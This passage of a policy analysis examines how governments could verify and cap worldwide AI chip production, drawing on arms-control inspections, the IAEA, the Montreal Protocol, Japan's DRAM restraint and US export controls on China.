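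Now suppose the manufacturers cheat. For the estimate to exceed the alarm level 95% of the time, true production has to lie another 1.645*σ* above it. The smallest excess that the test reliably finds is therefore

*E* = (1.645 + 1.645) × *σ* = 3.29*σ*,

which is 658,000 chips. A more accurate count reduces it in proportion:

| Standard error | In chips | Excess found with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
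| 5% | 500,000 | 1,645,000 |
| 2% | 200,000 | 658,000 |
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 164,500 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 32,900 |

Cheating by a smaller amount still risks detection. With the 2% error, 329,000 extra chips have an even chance of setting off the alarm, and 200,000 have about a 26% chance. Some governments would consider that risk a sufficient deterrent.

Whether 658,000 hidden chips matter depends on the purpose of the limit. The draft treaty would allow unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents. If the hidden chips were H100s, they would fill 41,125 clusters of that size. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ operations. At 40% of full speed, 658,000 H100s would reach it in a little over an hour, if someone could connect them all. To detect an excess of 16 chips reliably, inspectors would need a standard error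 of about 5 chips in 10 million. No estimate based on wafers or yields will be nearly that precise, so a treaty this strict has to track each chip.

However, the threshold of 16 applies to clusters, and a cap on annual production could have a more modest aim. If governments only wanted to stop the world's stock of chips from doubling every year or so, they could tolerate a hidden 6.6%.

How errors add up over time also depends on their cause. If each year's error is independent of the last, the errors partly cancel. Over five years of steady production, the standard error of the total grows to about 447,000 chips (200,000 × √5), and the test would detect a steady excess of 294,000 a year, by which time 1.47 million chips would be hidden. But a wrong assumption about yield could push the estimate in the same direction every year. The errors then don't cancel, so the standard error after five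 years is a million chips and the smallest detectable excess is 3.29 million in total.

Production is also growing. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, a count that always misses 2% of this computing power would miss about 2.5 times as much each year as the year before.

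### Missiles and plutonium

Arms inspectors have experience both of counting objects and of measuring bulk material.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. From July 1988 each side could keep up to 30 inspectors outside the gates of a former missile plant on the other's territory, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah. They checked departing vehicles around the clock until 31 May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's fact sheet *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*.

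The limit was zero, so a single banned missile would have proved a violation. But Votkinsk assembled a permitted missile, the SS-25, which inspectors had to distinguish from the banned SS-20. The Americans brought in an X-ray machine called CargoScan to measure the length and diameter of a missile's second stage inside its rail car. The Federation of American Scientists describes a serious dispute over installing it. An agreement in December 1989 clarified which equipment and procedures the inspectors could use.

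The 1991 START treaty came closer to what a chip cap would need, because it allowed some missiles. From January 1995, American monitors at the Votkinsk plant recorded a unique identifier on each SS-25, and later each SS-27, that left the plant. Their records matched the missiles with practically no error. This monitoring covered only plants with monitors at the gate, and the treaty relied on separate inspections for other sites.

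The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, often has to measure powders and liquids. Its inspectors start with the amount of plutonium a plant had at the beginning of a period, add what came in, and subtract what went out and what is there at the end. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for" and may be due to theft or measurement error. The agency's goal is to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, within a month.

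Lyman (2005) used an earlier calculation by Marvin Miller in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* to show how far large plants were from that goal. Japan's Rokkasho plant was to process about 7,500 kilograms of plutonium a year. With a 1% measurement error and one inventory a year, the same 3.29 formula gives 246 kilograms, more than 30 times the goal. Lyman, a critic of the agency, argued that it had dropped the formula from its standards partly because the results were embarrassing. The goals were never binding. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the advisers who proposed them in 1977 called them provisional guidelines.

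Lyman also collected cases of what happens when inspectors find a discrepancy. By 1994 a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan could not account for 69 kilograms of plutonium, much of it probably powder stuck inside the equipment. The operator refused to cut the equipment open until a campaign group publicised the problem, and then spent $100 million and about two years reducing the figure to under 10 kilograms. At Britain's Thorp plant in 2005, a leak of 190 kilograms went unnoticed for about eight months until the accounting staff noticed it.

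Finished AI chips, like missiles, are separate objects, and they leave no material stuck inside pipes as plutonium does, so inspectors who see every chip can count them with almost no error. During production, chips are more like plutonium, because a plant's yield is uncertain and its reject bins, like the scrap at Tokai, hold material of doubtful value that someone could later claim to have miscounted.

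Chips are also much easier to hide than missiles. At 60 to a wafer, 658,000 H100 dies would take up about 11,000 wafers, or some 440 standard boxes of 25, which would fit in one lorry. Inspectors at a chip plant would therefore have to check vans and perhaps bags, not just vehicles big enough for a missile, and rely more on cameras and seals inside. The IAEA already uses cameras and seals on a large scale. Scher and colleagues report that it has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in place and monitors over 700 nuclear facilities. By comparison, Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabs.

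### Estimates from outside the plants

Governments can estimate chip production from public information without anyone's permission, as Epoch AI already does. Its *AI Chip Sales* combines company revenue, statements to investors, analysts' estimates and media reports to work out how many accelerators the largest designers have sold. A newer project uses customs records to estimate where the chips went. By October 2026, it estimated that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China, including chips that China made itself.

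Liang (2026) reported that by July 2026 Epoch AI was also tracking more than 60 large data centres, in operation or under construction, with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents. That was roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power, which implies a total of about 44 million. The 658,000 hidden H100s in the example would match the capacity of more than three average data centres on this list.

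Ownership is easier to trace than location. Epoch AI had earlier traced about 78% of the world's chips to the companies that own them, though its *AI Chip Owners* still assigns "a significant minority" of the world's AI computing power to "Other". Its figures don't show who uses the chips, since developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs.

These estimates are valuable for research but too imprecise to verify a cap. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend from the central estimate by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If the declared total were 10 million and the error were that large, the alarm level would be 15 million, and true production would have to reach about 22.5 million before the test detected the excess 95% of the time. The error should be smaller for a world total than for a single chip model, because some errors cancel, but it would have to be much smaller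 still to match the precision of even a mediocre inspection.

Coverage is also incomplete, because Epoch AI leaves out smaller designers and unsold stock, and its estimate of Chinese ownership excludes smuggled chips. The evidence is not independent of the producers either, since Epoch AI (2026) relies partly on Nvidia's own statements about its largest customers to divide Nvidia's sales among the biggest cloud companies. Those statements carry some weight because a listed company that lies to investors risks prosecution, but a government that was secretly making chips would keep them out of the accounts.

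Outside estimates are more useful as a check on inspectors. If the inspectors reported 10 million chips but revenue, customs records and new data centres all suggested 20 million, governments would have good reason to ask where the inspectors had not looked.

### What inspectors would learn besides the total

The best evidence comes from inside the plants, and even owners who comply with the agreement have reasons to keep foreigners out. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this conflict is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement has to make a state's arming transparent enough to assure its rival, without revealing so much that the state becomes less secure. When no level of inspection meets both requirements, the states don't reach an agreement.

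Their model shows what detection contributes. A state that could arm in secret will keep to a deal if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

The left side is what the state could lose by cheating. *S* is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides a costly conflict, *λ* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, *τ* is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet, and *δ* discounts the future. The right side is what the state could gain, where *G* is the advantage of being newly armed over being punished and *k* is the cost of arming.

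A better count raises *τ* and so makes the deal easier to keep. A 26% chance of detection might be enough if the surplus is large and a few hundred thousand extra chips would bring little advantage. But even 95% might be too low if a small secret project could be decisive.

Letting inspectors in raises *τ*, but it can also improve the rival's prospects in a conflict, which may lead the rival to break the deal. Coe and Vaynman find that governments feared helping their rivals in this way in three periods. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count. In the Cold War, most agreements covered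 weapons that each side could monitor from outside, and the superpowers accepted inspections in the rare cases where inspectors would learn little else.

Inspectors could learn a lot of sensitive information at a chip plant. Chinese inspectors at TSMC might pick up process details that would help SMIC, or learn about unannounced designs. American inspectors at SMIC would see which foreign machines it still depends on, which would help officials draft the next export controls. Much of the production has nothing to do with AI, and the customers for those chips would also object.

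Inspectors could avoid exposing manufacturing secrets by staying at the factory gate, as US inspectors did at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk. They could count the accelerators that leave without seeing how they are made. This is persuasive for finished accelerators, since buyers and investors already know a lot about sales. It works less well for wafers and bare dies, because inspectors would need the yield to convert their count into finished accelerators, and manufacturers guard that figure closely.

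Where gate checks aren't enough, governments could restrict which inspectors enter a plant and what they see. For examining chip designs, Scher and Thiergart suggest a small group of experts from each country working under strict information security. For data centres that matter to national security, the draft treaty would give foreign inspectors less physical access and rely more on automated monitoring, which could also work at plants. The IAEA publishes guidelines for designing nuclear facilities that are easy to inspect. But a plant's owner who controls what the cameras can see may be able to hide activity from them, so each of these concessions sacrifices some coverage or independence.

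The inspectors could also come from an international body. Taiwan, where most of the important plants are, is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for chips. But they don't expect Washington and Beijing to leave the job entirely to such a body, and under their draft both governments would continue to verify compliance themselves.

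## What turns a count into a limit on output

If inspectors found that the world's plants had made 10.66 million accelerators against a limit of 10 million, somebody would still need the power to stop production. The governments would also need to agree in advance on what they were limiting, how much each producer could make, and what would happen to a producer that exceeded its limit.

### Authority over the producers

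*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) describes how a cap might work from year to year. Governments would set a world total for chip output and divide it among their own manufacturers, which would need licences to produce above a set level. A manufacturer that exceeded its quota or falsified its records could lose its licence, pay a fine, or lose access to lithography tools, rare earths and design software.

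The proposal's examples of governments that would allocate quotas are the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. China is not among them, and a cap without China would leave SMIC free to make as many logic dies as it could.

The penalties also suit a company that defies its own government. They are harder to apply between Washington and Beijing when a government has ordered the extra production itself, because nobody outside China can revoke SMIC's licence. Other governments could withhold supplies. Each side has some leverage here, since the United States and its allies sell the machines and software, and China refines most of the world's rare earths.

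A milder response would be to subtract the excess from next year's quota, so that an extra 660,000 chips this year would reduce next year's limit to 9.34 million. That seems right for honest mistakes, which would happen often because a plant's yield can exceed what its managers expected. But it would not deter a government that planned to leave the agreement before next year's quota applied.

Al Ramiah and colleagues take two existing schemes as models. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs according to expected legitimate use. A chip quota set that way would rise with the demand that a cap is supposed to hold back. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, is a closer model because its members agree to sell less than they could. But they have often exceeded their quotas, since each member gains by selling extra oil while the others' restraint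 keeps the price up.

### Sharing the quota

A cap on total output doesn't require assigning shares to buyers, but a government that fears its rival will want them assigned. If shares were based on where chips are made, Taiwan would get nearly everything. If they were based on where chips have ended up since 2022, which Epoch AI estimates is 72% in the United States and about 10% in China, a limit of 10 million H100-equivalents would give the United States 7.2 million and China about 1 million. Beijing would probably refuse to lock in its disadvantage by treaty, and Washington would probably refuse equal shares because they would end its lead in new chips.

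Naval powers made such a bargain in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and Japan left the treaty system in 1936.

Another drawback of basing shares on past production is that manufacturers will make as many chips as they can in the coming year if they expect it to be the baseline. Using a year that is already over avoids this, but it is unfair to a country whose industry is growing fast.

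### Choosing a unit

A quota's unit determines which chips a manufacturer will prefer to make. The table shows how many of some other Nvidia chips each quota would allow if it were just large enough for one million H100s, based on Nvidia's specifications.

| Quota set in | H20 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| H100-equivalents (16-bit) | 6,700,000 | 1,000,000 | 440,000 |
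| Logic dies | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Gigabytes of HBM | 833,000 | 567,000 | 417,000 |

Accelerators are the easiest unit to count, but a quota on them is also the easiest to get around legally. A B200 contains two large logic dies in one package, so a manufacturer that switched from H100s to B200s would supply 2.3 times the computing capacity under the same quota. Similarly, after Japan limited the number of cars it exported to America in 1981, car makers sent larger and better-equipped cars.

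Counting dies removes most of that gain, because each B200 die is only about 14% faster than an H100's. A limit on wafers works similarly but rewards better yields. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that chipmakers log each batch of wafers, but the quota would apply to chips, so inspectors would also have to estimate yields.

A quota could instead limit high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If it were set at the amount in a million H100s, the B200s it allowed would have about the same total speed as those H100s. But Groq and Cerebras make AI chips that rely on memory built into the logic die. An HBM quota would miss those chips and encourage other companies to design similar ones.

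A quota in H100-equivalents limits speed directly, but somebody has to rate every new chip model. Whoever does this must choose a number format, though Epoch AI, which uses 8-bit operations for its own figures, finds that the choice usually matters little because a chip's speed tends to double when the length of the numbers halves. A greater difficulty is that a manufacturer could restrict a chip's speed with software and remove the restriction after the rating. In 2021 Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed such a restriction, which it had put on a graphics card to slow cryptocurrency mining.

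Even an accurate rating can become misleading. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, partly because running agents depends heavily on memory and the connections between chips. Each H100-equivalent therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents. The best compromise is probably to set the limit in H100-equivalents, count finished accelerators, and revise the ratings every year.

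### How a limit on chips loosens

A cap on the number of chips weakens as chips improve. If the quota is fixed and computing capacity per chip grows at an annual rate of *g*, the capacity supplied each year will be (1 + *g*)ᵗ times its initial level after *t* years.

Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, estimated that performance in 16-bit arithmetic grows 36% a year. At that rate, a fixed quota of chips would supply 2.5 times as much computing capacity after three years and 4.7 times as much after five. To keep capacity constant, governments would have to cut the quota by 26% every year.

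The best chips have improved faster. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, has roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016. At that rate, about 80% a year, the computing capacity allowed under a fixed quota would grow 5.8-fold in three years. The comparison somewhat favours the GB300 because it combines two dies and gains speed from very short number formats, but a manufacturer under a quota would use the same methods.

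Google's TPUs show how quickly the mix of products can change. By Epoch AI's estimates, the average TPU supplied in the third quarter of 2024 had about a third of an H100's capacity, since many were small, cheap chips. The roughly 800,000 that Broadcom shipped two years later averaged 2.5 times an H100's capacity. A limit on the number of TPUs would have let their total capacity grow more than sevenfold in those two years.

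Even a loose cap could slow growth considerably. At the 2.5-fold annual growth shown in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the capacity sold each quarter would be almost 16 times as large after three years. If the number of chips were fixed and capacity per chip rose by 36% to 80% a year, it would be 2.5 to 5.8 times as large.

### Yearly output, the stock in use and idle plants

A limit on yearly production doesn't fix the number of chips in use. If *S* is the stock, *F* the production allowed each year and *R* the number that owners retire, then next year's stock is

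*S* + *F* − *R*.

In the long run, the stock settles at *F* multiplied by the life of a chip. Take a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents, close to the world total in mid-2026, and a limit of 10 million a year. If chips last five years, and a fifth of today's stock retires each year, the total rises to 50 million and stays there. If they last eight years, it reaches 80 million. Epoch AI says only that AI hardware generally lasts several years and that exact figures are controversial. The life of a chip would also depend on the cap, because owners who couldn't buy new chips would run their old ones for longer.

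Governments could limit the total stock of chips and let owners replace them one for one. They would then have to count existing chips, including any hidden ones, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect to be the hardest part of an agreement to enforce. They would also need to define "in use". Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but that, assuming a three-month delay between sale and operation, only about 16 million were running.

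Neither limit covers what the plants could make if their owners stopped complying. Suppose a country's plants can make 20 million H100-equivalents a year but keep to a limit of 10 million. If the country leaves the agreement and wants an extra 5 million, it needs perhaps ten months, four for the first additional wafers to become finished chips and six more to make the full quantity. If its plants could make only 12 million a year, the extra 5 million would take almost three years. With no spare capacity, it would have to build a plant first. TSMC's first plant in Arizona took from 2021 to late 2024 to reach volume production.

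Spare capacity may not look idle. A plant that costs many billions of dollars loses money when it isn't running, so its owner would use the lines to make phone processors and could switch them back to AI dies within one production cycle. An inspector would see a busy plant that complied with every rule. Limiting the lines for memory and packaging as well might help, since Epoch AI identified memory and packaging as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025.

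The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited both stock and capacity for this reason. Iran could keep up to 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. It also reduced its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to 6,104, and put most of the others into storage under international monitoring. The negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, after the United States withdrew from the agreement, and brought more centrifuges back into use.

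The optional cap in the MIRI draft is meant to prevent a rapid breakout, but it would limit annual output, not production capacity. A low limit would remove much of the commercial reason to build more plants, but a government could still pay for them.

### A yearly limit or a complete halt

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) outline a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips, which they expect rival states could verify "with ease". They see no technological obstacle to verifying that a plant has shut down, for example from satellite images and electricity use. They think inspecting working plants, including checking a maximum number of chips, would need significant effort. Scher had been more optimistic about inspections in an earlier paper with Thiergart.

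A halt is easy to verify only when a plant closes altogether. The plants that make AI dies also make chips for phones and computers, and it is hard to imagine governments closing them all. If they stayed open, satellite images wouldn't show what was on the wafers, so verifying a halt in AI chip production would require inspectors inside the plants.

A halt also leaves the most spare capacity. With plants able to make 20 million H100-equivalents a year, a country that abandoned a halt could produce 5 million more than allowed within three months of the initial delay ending. A country that had been producing 10 million a year all along would need six months to exceed its limit by the same amount. This advantage would shrink if the plants lost their engineers or sold their machines. Meanwhile the existing stock would wear out, falling by 8 million a year in the five-year example.

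Barnett and colleagues suggest that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even without controls on existing chips, but only if governments acted early enough. That argument has weakened as the stock of chips has grown. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips, which would lengthen breakout time because a violator would have to start making chips again. They decided that the extra time was not clearly worth losing every useful application of the chips, given that inspectors could monitor them instead.

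A yearly limit seems the better choice for governments that want to slow AI development and can tolerate some growth. They can start with a generous limit, find out whether the inspections work, and tighten it later. A halt makes more sense if they believe any further computing capacity is dangerous, but then they would also need to deal with the existing chips.

### Why few proposals include a cap

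Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals in July 2026. Six track chip production, but only two cap it, the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues and the one by Scher and colleagues. Those two are also the only ones that include export controls on chipmaking equipment.

The contrast is less striking than it looks, because four of the eight are studies of verification rather than complete agreements, and didn't need to include a production limit. Of the four that limit how much computing a training run may use, two also cap production.

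The two proposals without production caps, by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations. They would also limit processing speed to the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s in Miotti's proposal and 100,000 in Aguirre's. If inspectors can enforce these rules on how chips are used, manufacturers can make more chips without anyone using them for forbidden training, and a production cap would mainly prevent harmless work.

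But this depends on being able to check what chips are doing, which Harack and colleagues think will take years of work. In the meantime, a cap is a useful second defence because it limits how much computing power could be misused if the checks failed. Unlike tracking, though, a cap means that manufacturers lose sales, customers pay more, and governments have to settle the argument over shares.

A cap may also achieve less than its supporters hope. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how much computing power researchers used to develop a catalogue of improvements to AI algorithms, and how many of those improvements would have been possible under various caps. It concludes that caps on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The study concerns limits on what a researcher or developer can use, but a worldwide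 production cap would have the same problem, because better algorithms let people do more with the chips they have.

### Japan's memory chips after 1986

Governments have tried to restrain chip production before. By 1986 Japanese companies made roughly three-quarters of the world's DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers. American companies accused them of dumping (selling abroad below cost). Under the US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement, signed that September, the United States suspended its dumping cases. In return, the US Commerce Department set minimum prices for each Japanese company based on that company's costs, and Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) agreed to monitor costs and export prices, including prices in third countries.

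The agreement did not limit output. But minimum prices are hard to maintain when factories make more chips than people will buy at those prices, and traders were soon reselling cheap chips across borders. In early 1987 MITI therefore asked manufacturers to make less DRAM. It had no quota law, so it published demand forecasts, which companies understood as targets, and relied on informal instructions known as "administrative guidance". Companies usually followed these instructions because they needed the ministry's goodwill and export licences.

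Washington had no inspectors in the Japanese plants and judged the results largely by prices. In April 1987 it imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese goods, partly because companies were still selling chips too cheaply in third countries. By 1988 some common memory chips cost more than twice as much on the open market as they had a year earlier, and American computer makers couldn't buy as many as they needed. Economists disagree about how much MITI's guidance contributed to the increase, because demand for computers was booming and manufacturers were switching to a new generation of chip.

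Buyers in third countries also paid more, although their governments had not signed anything. The European Community complained under GATT, the world trade agreement of the time, and in 1988 a panel ruled that Japan's restrictions on cheap exports to third countries broke the rules. Samsung, in South Korea, was subject to neither MITI's guidance nor the minimum prices. It earned large profits from the shortage, expanded, and became the world's largest DRAM maker in the early 1990s. Japan's restraint came at a good time for Samsung, which also had other strengths, including its heavy investment during the earlier slump.

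A government with influence over a few dominant companies can reduce output quickly, even without a formal cap. But MITI's restraint covered only Japanese plants and did not stop customers from buying elsewhere.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was designed for the problem that Japan's guidance did not address. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The first ones it covered were CFCs, used in refrigerators and foams, and halons, used in fire extinguishers.

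The Montreal Protocol's unit resembles the H100-equivalent. Each country multiplies the tonnes of each chemical by a rating of the damage it does to the ozone layer, which is 1 for the common chemical CFC-11 and 10 for the most harmful halon. These ratings are harder to game than chip ratings, because a manufacturer can't redesign CFC-11 to do more damage under the same rating.

The treaty limits two quantities in each country, production and consumption. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so officials don't need to track the chemical to every refrigerator. This would neatly solve the problem of sharing a chip quota. If Taiwan made 9 million H100-equivalents and exported 8.9 million, its consumption would be 100,000. Governments could then set a production limit for Taiwan and negotiate separate consumption limits for the United States and China.

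The original schedule froze CFCs at their level in 1986, a year that had already passed, and then halved them by 1998. Later amendments required rich countries to end most production by 1996 and developing countries to do so by 2010. Countries could transfer production allowances to one another if the total didn't rise. The American government gave companies allowances based on their past output, and Congress taxed the chemicals, partly to recover the windfall companies would make as prices rose.

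Members also had to stop importing the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop exporting to them. A factory in a non-member country could therefore sell only to a small and shrinking market. Taiwan couldn't join because most governments don't recognise it as a state, but it followed the rules anyway to avoid the restrictions. That is an encouraging precedent for a chip agreement, which would depend on Taiwan more than on almost anywhere else.

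Compliance was good but imperfect. In the mid-1990s smugglers brought large quantities of CFCs into the United States from countries that could still make them cheaply. The tax and the approaching ban had raised US prices. Russia missed the 1996 deadline, and foreign donors paid to close its plants. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Other researchers traced around half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after Chinese authorities acted.

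The scientists discovered this by measuring the air, without visiting a factory or asking anyone's permission. AI chips leave no such trace in the air. Companies could also replace CFCs with other chemicals within a few years, and no government thought that a secret stock of CFCs might decide a war. The treaty is a good model for designing a cap, but its success is weaker evidence of whether rivals would obey a cap on chips.

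### Would a cap reward producers outside it?

A cap that works makes chips scarce, which raises the price that anyone outside the agreement can charge. Epoch AI put the price of an H100 at $26,000 in 2025. If a cap doubled that price, a manufacturer outside the agreement that sold 100,000 equivalent chips a year would earn an extra $2.6 billion a year. Nobody knows how far prices would rise, but both Samsung and the CFC smugglers responded to this kind of incentive.

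The usual reply is that new plants are slow to build and hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a plant that could make frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to keep secret today, and they expect this to remain true for some years. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to spotting new plants being built. Even a government that ignored the cost would need years to build one, which should give others time to respond. This protection could weaken if better algorithms made older, simpler chips good enough for dangerous work.

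This is a strong reply about secret plants, but Samsung didn't hide its factories, and a country outside a chip agreement wouldn't need to hide its own. Members could refuse to buy its chips, as members of the Montreal Protocol refused to buy CFCs from non-members, but that would have little effect on a country with enough customers at home, such as China. SMIC already has plants and makes AI dies without EUV machines, and Chinese companies would have a strong reason to buy more of SMIC's chips if a cap made Nvidia's scarcer.

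## How denial works and what it does to counts and caps

Denial can achieve much of its purpose without covering SMIC, whereas a cap that leaves SMIC out may fail. The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since October 2022 without counting the world's production or asking China to agree. Denial is the only one of the three measures a government has tried on a large scale, and four years of rules show where chips still get through. Denial can also make a later count harder, because a country that can't buy chips has reasons to make its own and to hide the ones it gets.

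### What a government needs to deny chips

Denial hurts a buyer only if no other supplier offers something nearly as good. China can buy from Huawei, but the best American chips of late 2025 had about five times the performance of Huawei's best, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit* by McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute. McGuire expected the ratio to reach 17 by the second half of 2027.

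The government also has to know who the real buyer is. A cloud company in Singapore may want chips for its own business, or it may be buying for a company in Beijing. Exporters can search corporate filings for hidden owners before a sale, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that this check can't monitor a customer afterwards. The customer might resell the chips, or it might keep them and rent out their computing power over the internet, in which case no chip crosses a border. So a government that wants to deny computing power, not just hardware, needs some control over resale and remote use.

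A country that denies chips to another also needs its laws to reach the seller. TSMC is Taiwanese, so American officials rely on the "foreign direct product" rule. Under this rule, the United States claims authority over chips from foreign plants that use American technology, software or equipment, as all advanced chip plants do. TSMC complies because it wants to keep its American customers and machines. SMIC also has American equipment, but Beijing is very unlikely to let it obey an American order to refuse Huawei.

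None of this requires a figure for total output. An official who reviews an order only has to know whose it is.

Denial doesn't require the rival's consent either. On 17 November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the latest American rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), and the rule took effect two days later.

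### Thresholds and subsidiaries, 2022 to 2024

The first rule, issued on 7 October 2022, required a licence to sell China any chip above certain performance thresholds. According to McGuire, it covered chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. Nvidia soon designed versions for China that fell just below the thresholds.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes what followed in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS learned that some permitted chips could train AI models nearly as well as the forbidden ones, so it changed the thresholds in October 2023. Chips could also reach China through other countries, so BIS began to require licences for exports to dozens of them.

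Chinese companies could also buy chips through subsidiaries abroad, so from November 2023 exporters needed a licence to supply any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company was. BIS had to restate this requirement in May 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*), presumably because some exporters believed it had lapsed with the AI Diffusion Rule.

Chinese companies could also get around the thresholds by designing their own accelerators and having foreign foundries make them. In October 2023 BIS added 13 Chinese entities involved in designing such chips to the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. It also told foundries to treat high-bandwidth memory combined with more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign (the H100 has 80 billion). In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory and on more kinds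 of chipmaking machine, since China could use both to make accelerators at home.

### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

The warning sign did not stop Huawei from getting chips made at TSMC. TSMC made the chips for Sophgo, a Chinese designer, but they turned out to be Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. McGuire estimates that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

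Huawei's 910C combines two dies, so three million dies would be enough for 1.5 million 910Cs if Huawei could get enough memory. Most estimates of Huawei's 2025 output fall between 200,000 and 400,000 finished chips. At that rate, a single failure of denial may have supplied Huawei with enough logic dies for four to seven years.

Yet an inspector at the plant would have counted every one of these dies, and a cap on TSMC's output would have included them all. TSMC knew how many wafers it had processed and was mistaken only about whose they were.

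BIS responded in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule. It had concluded that foundries often couldn't tell what they were making. A customer might misstate a chip's performance, and the contract might forbid the foundry to examine the design, which is hard to interpret anyway. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the performance threshold, either alone or after another company had packaged several dies together. So BIS based the rule on two facts a manufacturer can check itself: the production process and the number of transistors.

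Under the rule, a foundry must presume that any logic chip made with a process at the 16/14-nanometre level or better is a restricted data-centre chip. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) describes three ways to overcome the presumption. A designer that BIS has approved, or one in a temporary "authorized" category, can vouch for the chip's performance. Otherwise the foundry can package the chip itself, outside China, and attest that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, or an approved packaging company can do the same. The limit rises in stages to 40 billion in 2029 for chips without high-bandwidth memory.

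Foundries also have to send BIS quarterly reports on restricted chips they make for authorized designers. They don't have to report on approved designers, which are mostly large Western companies, including Nvidia. This rule makes sense for catching front companies, which are more likely to be new customers, but the reports are almost useless for counting chips because they leave out the companies that order most of the world's AI dies.

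It is unclear how far the foundry rule has been enforced. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate rule that had created the worldwide licence requirement the foundry presumption was meant to work with. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote in August 2026 that the announcement had left it unclear whether TSMC could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the new checks, and he asked the government to enforce the foundry rule. Tom's Hardware says the administration had declined to enforce the foundry rule itself, but in the letter it quotes, Moolenaar complains only of ambiguity.

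### Licensed sales and smuggling

In 2025 American policy shifted towards selling AI chips to China. In August the administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of some chips there in return for 15 percent of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). In December it approved sales of the H200, and in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. None of these changes closed a gap in the controls. McGuire attributes the H200 decision partly to a fear that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor, and supporters of sales hoped to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips.

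The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also suspended a rule that extended the Entity List's restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies. It had issued the rule in September 2025 because a listed company could otherwise keep buying through a subsidiary that wasn't on the list. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspends the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, as part of a trade truce with China.

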